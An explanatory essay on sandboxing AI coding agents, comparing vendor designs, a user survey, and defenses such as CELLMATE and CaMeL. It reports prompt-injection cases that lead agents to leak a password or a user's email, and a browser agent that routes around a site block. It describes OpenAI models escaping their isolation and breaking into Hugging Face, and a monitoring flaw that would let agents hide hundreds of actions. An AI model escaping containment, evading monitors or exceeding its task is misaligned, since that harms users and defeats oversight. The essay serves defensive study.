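The simplest protection is to ask the user before each risky action. At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run most commands or use the network. Anthropic relied on most users being developers who could judge a command. Within weeks it saw approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts pay less attention to each one. Users approved about 93% of the prompts.

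Most of the commands an agent proposes are probably harmless, so that figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But it shows how they can get into the habit of approving, since they refused only about one prompt in 14, and presumably few of the refused commands were dangerous. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, who work on Cursor, write in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that the problem gets worse when developers run several agents at once and have to switch between their prompts.

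Users can also list commands that need no approval, but Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* reports that these lists were often too broad. Even `find`, which searches for files, can delete the files it finds or start another program for each result. Cursor restricted what the commands could access rather than making the lists more detailed.

### Claude Code's sandbox

In October 2025 Anthropic added an optional sandbox for the commands that Claude Code runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the sandbox uses Seatbelt on the Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap starts a program with its own view of the files and network, much as a container does. Any program that a command starts inherits the same limits.

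By default, a command can read almost the whole computer but write only in the project folder. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a broker that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each site's name against a list and asks the user about any site not on it.

The file and network limits depend on each other. With free network access, a hijacked agent could send the user's SSH keys to an attacker. With permission to write anywhere, it could add a command to the terminal's startup file. The next time the user opened a terminal, that command would run outside the sandbox with free network access.

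Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files without restriction by default, as Microsoft's and Adobe's first sandboxes did. Its limit on network access compensates for much of this, and users can block reading of particular folders.

### Installing a package in the sandbox

Suppose the user asks Claude Code to add a charting library to a JavaScript project, and one of the packages that the library needs is malicious. The sandbox is on, and the user has chosen the mode that runs sandboxed commands without asking. Anthropic's documentation implies roughly this sequence:

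1. Claude Code starts npm, the usual tool for installing JavaScript packages.
2. npm tries to contact the package registry. If the registry isn't on the list yet, the user gets a prompt and allows it.
3. npm saves the packages in the project folder. It also tries to write to its cache in the user's home folder, and the operating system refuses.
4. If the installation fails because of this, Claude can ask to run npm again outside the sandbox. A user who agrees gives the malicious package all their own rights. It is safer to add the cache folder to the places where commands may write, so suppose the user does that.
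5. npm runs the malicious package's installation script, still inside the sandbox. The script can read the user's SSH keys. When it tries to send them to the attacker's server, the user gets a prompt about an unfamiliar site.
6. The script tries to change the terminal's startup file, and the operating system refuses. It can still change the project's source code.

The sandbox gives the user fewer decisions to make, but a wrong answer in step 4 or 5 can still give the attacker the keys. A company can remove the option to rerun commands outside the sandbox.

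Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. MCP servers, which connect an agent to services such as databases, run outside the sandbox. Hooks, which are commands set to run automatically at certain points in a session, also run outside it. When Claude controls the screen, it uses the real desktop. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate "sandbox runtime".

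If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without the sandbox. OpenSSH handled a failed system-call filter on Linux similarly until 2026.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Betts and colleagues report that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The figures measure different things among different users, so they don't show which sandbox is better, and neither measures how many attacks a sandbox prevented.

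### Which agents start in a sandbox

Codex already sandboxed commands by default in early October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025). Commands can currently write only in the workspace and have no network access unless the user allows it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The code editor Zed also sandboxes its agent's terminal by default.

Users of Gemini CLI have to turn on its sandbox themselves, according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. On a Mac, the sandbox's default profile limits writing but allows broad reading and open network access, so a hijacked agent could read the user's keys and send them away. In June 2026, Google replaced Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI for consumer accounts, though business customers can still use the old program (Google, 2026). Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows that the new program's sandbox is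 off by default and its approval prompts are on.

Cursor first offered its sandbox to individual subscribers on Macs, through a setting called "Run in Sandbox". In February 2026, about a third of requests on supported systems ran with the sandbox.

| | Does it start in a sandbox? | Where can sandboxed commands write? | Network access in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Workspace, temporary folders | Off |
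| Zed | Yes | Project folders | Off |
| Claude Code | No | Project folder | Listed sites, with prompts for new ones |
| Gemini CLI on a Mac | No | Project folder | Open |
| Antigravity CLI | No | Inside a container | No access to the local network |
| Cursor | Depends on a setting | Workspace, temporary folder | Off |

Codex, Cursor and Zed also protect some or all of the project's `.git` folder, where the version-control program Git keeps its data. The folder can contain scripts that Git runs when, for example, the user saves a change to the project's history. If an agent could add such a script, Git would later run it outside the sandbox.

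The cloud version of Codex installs packages in a setup phase before the agent starts. This phase has network access and any passwords the user has supplied. The agent then runs without the passwords and, by default, without network access. A malicious installation script could still use the passwords and the network, because it would run during setup.

Users who turn on a sandbox that is off by default may also turn it off again when it causes problems. The blogger DeepakNess turned on the sandbox in Google's Antigravity, then kept getting prompts to run a command that changes the ownership of npm's cache folder. npm had probably reported the sandbox's refusal as a file ownership problem. DeepakNess turned the sandbox off again.

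Agents can misread these failures too. Cursor's agent kept retrying blocked commands unchanged, so its developers rewrote the error messages to name the restriction responsible and sometimes suggest asking for more access. The agent then recovered from blocked commands much better.

### Windows needed a different design

When David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox. Users had to approve nearly every command or let the agent do anything. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why the existing options didn't fit:

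- AppContainer suits apps that know in advance what they need, but an agent may run Git, Python, compilers and anything else a developer uses.
- Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual desktop, would have separated Codex from the user's real files and tools. It is also missing from the Home edition of Windows.
- Low integrity, which Internet Explorer 7 used, would have meant marking the project folder as low. Every other low-integrity process on the computer could then have written there too.

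Google did choose low integrity for Gemini CLI on Windows, and files keep the low marking after the session ends.

OpenAI's first prototype used a restricted token, as Chrome's renderer does, but applied the second check only to writes. The developers created a special identity for the sandbox and gave it write access to the project folder. Network access was harder to block without administrator rights. The prototype set environment variables that sent network tools to a dead address, but a program could ignore those variables.

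Windows Firewall could block the network reliably, but it couldn't apply a rule only to processes with the restricted token. OpenAI therefore created two extra Windows users, one with network access and one without, and ran the agent's commands under one of them. Android had separated apps by user ID in 2008 for similar reasons. Creating the extra users makes installation more complicated and requires an administrator's approval.

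### MicroVMs and Sandlock

Docker Sandboxes, released in January 2026, gives each agent its own microVM and lets the agent work without approval prompts by default. The program is free, but its source code isn't public. Docker describes the start-up time as "seconds".

Virtual machines have other drawbacks. Cursor rejected them for its Mac sandbox because of their start-up time and memory use. An agent in a Linux microVM can't test native Mac apps. Anthropic ran the first version of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, entirely inside a virtual machine, and the program became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent out, so that only the code the agent executes still runs in the virtual machine. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

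Sandlock is a Linux process sandbox designed for agents that run many short commands. Landlock and seccomp enforce the rules that can be fixed in advance, such as which folders a command may read. When a decision depends on runtime information, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor process, which acts as a broker.

Seccomp filters can't check network addresses, for the same reason they can't check file names. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses that same copy to make the connection itself. It can also apply rules to particular web addresses and types of request, though for encrypted traffic the sandboxed program must trust a special certificate. A user can preview a command's changes to files and discard them.

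Wang and Zheng list these approximate start-up times:

| | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker container | 300 ms |

Their own start-up test covered only Sandlock and Docker. If an agent runs 30 commands a minute and starts a new sandbox for each, Docker adds 9 seconds of waiting per minute and Sandlock adds about 0.2 seconds. The difference matters much less for a product that starts one microVM and keeps it for the whole task.

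When Sandlock's supervisor checks network messages, a small exchange takes 55 microseconds instead of 20, a difference too small to notice when an agent calls an online service. Sandlock doesn't run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, which rules out Debian 12's original kernel. It also shares the host's kernel, so Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM for running programs from hostile strangers on one machine.

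### A small survey of users

Before building SideKernel, Dimitrios Prasakis asked people online whether they used "an isolation environment" for coding agents. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents:

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Currently use a sandbox | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one but stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Have never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 (60%) had never considered it. Eleven didn't know of any good options, nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult (people could give more than one reason). Making sandboxes easier to use would therefore not get most of this group to use them unless they were also on by default.

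The 33 current and former users had more practical complaints. Eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, eight had trouble with network connections, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Of the seven who had stopped, six said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

Prasakis calls the survey informal and warns against generalizing from it. The respondents came from the author's professional contacts, Georgia Tech forums and a startup community in Zurich, and a third worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis therefore thinks real adoption is probably much lower than 38.2%.

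But the survey may also undercount sandbox users, because some agents come with a sandbox. Seven of the 35 respondents who had "never" used a sandbox said their agent's built-in one was enough. Counting them as users would raise the share from 38.2% to 48.5%. Codex users may also be using a sandbox without having thought about it, and 26 of the 68 respondents used Codex, some alongside other agents. The survey is better evidence of how many people deliberately chose a sandbox than of how many agents run in one.

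SideKernel is designed to remove the three most common barriers. Prasakis compared it with four other microVM products in 23 tests of convenience, such as whether installed packages survive a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes passed 19 each, and the other three passed 12 each. Prasakis designed both SideKernel and the tests, so the tie with Docker is weak evidence of SideKernel's convenience. The tests didn't measure security.

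### Which incidents came first?

*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Codex used Seatbelt, seccomp and Landlock for sandboxing. These mechanisms are years older than coding agents. Landlock, the newest, has been in Linux since 2021.

| | First shipped | On by default | No longer optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on Mac and Linux | By October 2025 | By October 2025 | Still optional |
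| Claude Code | October 2025 | Not yet | Still optional |
| Cursor on Mac | Late 2025 | Depends on a setting | Still optional |
| Codex on Windows | By May 2026 | By May 2026 | Still optional |

Coding agents had already been involved in some incidents by October 2025, when Anthropic announced its sandbox. That July, an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database. In August, malicious versions of the developer tool Nx started Claude Code and other agents on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys. Anthropic's announcement mentions neither incident and gives approval fatigue and the danger of prompt injection as the reasons for the sandbox.

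Researchers also reported flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. Three of them let an attacker run code before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In the clearest case, the code ran from a hook in the project's settings, and the sandbox for shell commands wouldn't have confined it.

OpenAI's later Auto-review feature has a second AI agent judge requests to leave the Codex sandbox. Claw Times notes that OpenAI launched it days after a Cursor agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS. The timing alone is weak evidence that the two are connected, and Codex already had its sandbox by then. An OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which was also after every date in the table.

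No vendor named an attack on its own product as the reason for its sandbox, so on this evidence the sandboxes don't count as responses to incidents. Anthropic came closest to acting on foresight, because it expected prompt injection to succeed sometimes. All three companies also had a commercial reason that earlier vendors mostly lacked. Cursor wanted fewer interruptions, and OpenAI wanted to give Windows users a better option than constant approvals or no restrictions.

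Unlike the precautions that Rogers described, an agent's sandbox has an immediate reward, because the user can stop clicking "approve". But users can get the same reward without a sandbox, by using the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option in Claude Code and Antigravity CLI or the "full access" mode in Codex. OpenAI's internal settings allow its staff to run Codex only in sandboxed modes.

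## What a process sandbox does not stop an agent from doing

A sandboxed agent can still misuse everything its user lets it access. The same is true of a browser's renderer, but a renderer needs very little to turn a page into a picture, and with Site Isolation it holds only one website's data. An agent, however, is useful because it has access to its user's mail, code and passwords.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, is an extreme case. To act for its user, it needs keys for AI services, logins for the user's accounts, local files and third-party plug-ins, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026). By May 2026, six months after its release, the project had more than 100 published vulnerabilities. Even if all of them were fixed, the assistant would still have the user's logins and take in text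 from strangers.

### The confused deputy

An agent working in a logged-in browser has a lot of ambient authority, because every website treats the agent's clicks as the user's own. Ambient authority is the set of rights a program gets just by running in a user's session.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example of the danger, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write to a system folder because it recorded statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

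The operating system had checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but not on whose behalf it was writing. A program is a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its rights for their own purposes.

*The Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture, describes a remedy in which the process that launches the compiler opens the debugging file itself and passes the compiler only the file descriptor. If the launcher has no right to open the billing file, it has no descriptor to pass. Chrome's upload window and Android's file picker work similarly.

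This is harder to do with an agent. The compiler received file names and program code separately, so its programmers could treat them differently. A language model receives the user's request, web pages and the results of its commands as one stretch of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the rest.

Pirch and colleagues tested four OpenClaw-type agents, including one designed for security and one that runs inside a protective wrapper. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. They also enforced file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, an arrangement that OpenSSH abandoned in 2002. Such agents usually come with written instructions to resist prompt injection, but the model reads these as more text, and later text can override them.

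### Publishing a secret without breaking a rule

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to investigate a bug report on a public bug tracker and reply to it. The code is in a private project folder, which also contains a settings file with a database password. The sandbox lets the agent use only that folder and connect only to the bug tracker.

A stranger has added text to the report that misleads the agent into including the project's settings in its reply.

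| What the agent does | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the bug report | The bug tracker is an approved site | Allowed |
| Reads the code and the settings file | The agent may read the project folder | Allowed |
| Posts a reply that contains the password | The bug tracker is an approved site | Allowed |

An agent can leak a password without breaking any of the sandbox's file or network rules. Suppose it reads a permitted file that contains a password, then includes the password in a reply it posts to a public page at a permitted address. The kernel allows both the read and the post because the rules permit them. To block the reply, the sandbox would have to detect that one line was a password and that strangers could read the page.

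Stricter rules help only up to a point. The developer should hide the settings file if the agent doesn't need it. But the agent may need it to run the program and reproduce the bug, and the code itself may be confidential. Blocking access to the bug tracker would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from posting the reply the developer asked for.

A list of approved sites stops cruder attacks, which send data to a site that isn't on the list. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a real attack of this kind on OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Text in a GitHub bug report made the agent look up the user's private email address on another site and send it to the attacker's site. The list doesn't stop an attacker who can read the secret on an approved site, because the agent never has to contact the attacker's site.

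Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%.

### Rules about what an action means

The developer in the example would want a rule such as "publish nothing from the private project", and a shopper might want "spend at most $50". System calls are too low-level to express such rules, and so are an agent's clicks. A click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on what is displayed. When Meng and colleagues blocked a browser agent from going directly to a site, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

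Their own system, CELLMATE, checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, because an order or a deletion has to reach the website to have any effect. A purchase would go like this:

1. The shop publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists the requests its website accepts and what each one does, such as showing the cart or placing an order.
2. The shop's developers, or someone else the user trusts, write policies for these actions. One might allow orders up to a chosen amount.
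3. The user asks the agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for at most $50. A language model that sees only this request and the available policies picks the fewest that will do.
4. The user confirms the choice. Nothing on a web page can change it afterwards.
5. A browser extension checks every request and blocks actions that the policies don't allow.

Even the $50 limit needs care, because it would permit two orders of $49. CELLMATE can therefore count orders too.

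To test the system, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that directly carried out attackers' goals, such as deleting a project, on GitLab, a site for sharing code. CELLMATE blocked all 12. It lengthened a 13.93-second test by between 7.25% and 15%, depending on the size of the sitemap. The three language models they tried picked exactly the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in each category. On shopping tasks, the least accurate model was wrong five times in 149.

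All 12 attacks needed an action that the user's task didn't. The researchers acknowledge that CELLMATE can't prevent the misuse of a permitted action. They give the example of a policy that lets the agent comment on bug reports but doesn't check what the comments contain.

CELLMATE also makes agents less convenient to use. It refuses a request to "purchase a coffee maker" because the user hasn't named a shop. Each website needs a sitemap, and the researchers wrote the one for GitLab by hand. If a sitemap is incomplete, the user may get no more protection than before.

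Google announced a simpler scheme for Chrome's own agent in December 2025. The agent gets one list of sites it may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A part of the system that hasn't seen the pages' contents decides whether a new site is relevant enough to add. The scheme requires no work from websites, but Meng and colleagues consider the two levels coarse. An agent allowed to click and type on a shopping site can empty the cart as well as fill it. The limits most hinder tasks that involve many sites, such as comparing prices, because each new site has to be judged relevant first.

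IsolateGPT separates the third-party apps connected to an AI assistant, much as a phone separates its apps. The apps can exchange data with each other only through a narrow interface that requires permission. Rashidi reports that this added less than 30% to the running time of most queries tested. The isolation is most inconvenient for tasks that combine several apps, which are often the reason for using an assistant.

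Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, adapts Chromium's Rule of 2. Within one session, an agent may do at most two of these things without supervision:

- process untrusted text;
- use private data or sensitive systems;
- change something or communicate with the outside.

The agent in the bug-report example does all three, so a person would have to approve its reply. Meta's rule is design advice rather than software, so it has no speed or success rate to measure. Its drawback is that many useful tasks, including answering email, need all three, and supervising them brings back the approval prompts that people stop reading.

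CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, splits the agent itself into parts. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't take any actions, extracts information from untrusted text. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every action. So text in a bug report can supply a false value but can't add a step to the program.

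CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes office work and banking, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense. The loss would probably be larger for a coding agent. Debugging often means reading unfamiliar text and then deciding what to do next, and CaMeL deliberately limits how much that text can influence the plan.

These designs were made for different kinds of agent. If each could control both the project folder and the bug tracker, they would probably treat the database password as follows:

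| Design | What happens to the password |
|---|---|
| CELLMATE | The agent publishes it, if the task requires both reading the settings and commenting |
| Chrome's site lists | The agent publishes it, if both places are on the right lists |
| IsolateGPT | The transfer needs permission, which the user may give because the task requires some exchange |
| Agents Rule of Two | A person reviews the reply and may notice the password |
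| CaMeL | The policy check can refuse the reply, because the password came from a private file |

Only CaMeL tracks the password from the file to the reply, so only it can automatically block this reply and still allow an ordinary one. It can do this only if someone has written a policy that keeps the project's data off public pages.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability in July 2026 got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Unlike the agent that published the password, these models crossed a boundary meant to contain them. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that in similar hacks disclosed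 by Anthropic and Meta, the models already had internet access, by design or by mistake.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then worked through these workloads one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes the new requirements:

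- Code written by a model has to run in a stronger sandbox. So does other software that a model's output could compromise.
- Breaking into one workload or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.
- Workloads share fewer services and hold fewer permanent rights, and OpenAI is building automated attacks to test the boundaries continuously.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a serious alarm if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

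*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these changes were not enough. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out.

OpenAI had already reduced the number of connections out of its training environment, but had kept some for services that handled measurements, logs and logins. In almost all of these services, the agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between tasks that should have been isolated.

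One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the flaw in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

The monitoring also had weaknesses. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from it. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented sandboxing as one of several layers, alongside training models to behave as intended, blocking harmful uses and monitoring. According to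 EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the incident had shown that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

### Six lessons from older software

Turning the sandbox on by default is as important for agents as it was for OpenSSH and Adobe Reader, because many users never think to turn it on. Rashidi describes a review of 290 reports of agent misuse, which found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant approval prompts. A default sandbox gives them an option in between. It wouldn't have protected the database password, though, and users may trust the agent with more secrets because they know it has a sandbox.

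Only part of an agent's broker can be kept small. OpenSSH's monitor accepts a short list of requests in a fixed order, so people can inspect the code that handles them. CELLMATE's extension is also fairly simple, since it mostly looks up requests in a table. But GitLab alone has about 190 documented functions to list in such a table, and every other website has its own. A language model also chooses the policies, and nobody can check that choice line by line. A sensible division is to let the model propose the policy and have a small program enforce it, as CELLMATE does.

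OpenAI's experience strongly supports counting every reachable service as part of the boundary. Suppose each service has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets an agent out. With five services, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). With 20, it is 88%. OpenAI could remove connections because its models can train offline, but a user's agent has to keep many of them. An agent can also leak a secret through a flawless service if the service's purpose is to publish what people send it.

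Compatibility problems delayed Firefox's sandbox for years and drove some developers out of the Mac App Store. They still matter for the programs an agent runs, since developers won't give up their compilers or rewrite the websites they use. The agent itself is more flexible than an old add-on. Cursor found that an agent can adapt when an error message explains what was blocked, so designers can refuse more of its requests if they explain why. But the agent may find another way to do what the rule was meant to prevent, as the browser agent did with DuckDuckGo.

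Easy policies helped pledge spread through OpenBSD, but a policy can be easy to write and still be useless. Lists of forbidden commands, for example, are easy to write, but many can be bypassed. Rashidi cites a study that used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of trick. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what is permitted and refuse the rest therefore holds for agents too.

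Deciding in advance what to allow is harder for an agent than for a file converter, because the converter's developer knows which files it needs, while an agent's needs change with every request. Choosing from policies that experts have already written, as CELLMATE does, looks more promising than asking users to write their own. Mistakes in those policies remain a problem, and Rashidi found that none of the enforcement methods in the survey dealt with them.

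Agent designers should also expect to divide their systems again, and sooner than browser makers did. Google turned on Site Isolation for all desktop sites almost ten years after Chrome got its first sandbox. OpenAI had to rebuild its defenses a second time about two months after the July incident.

For agents that work with private data, the next division probably has to be inside the agent, between the text it reads and the decisions it makes. CaMeL is one attempt at this. Another system in Rashidi's survey, PORTICO, gives an agent permissions that expire when it finishes each part of a task. The coding agent could lose access to the settings file as soon as it had reproduced the bug, but the password would still be in the text the model works from. Starting a new session would remove it, but the agent would also lose what it had learned about the bug unless someone passed that on without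 the password.
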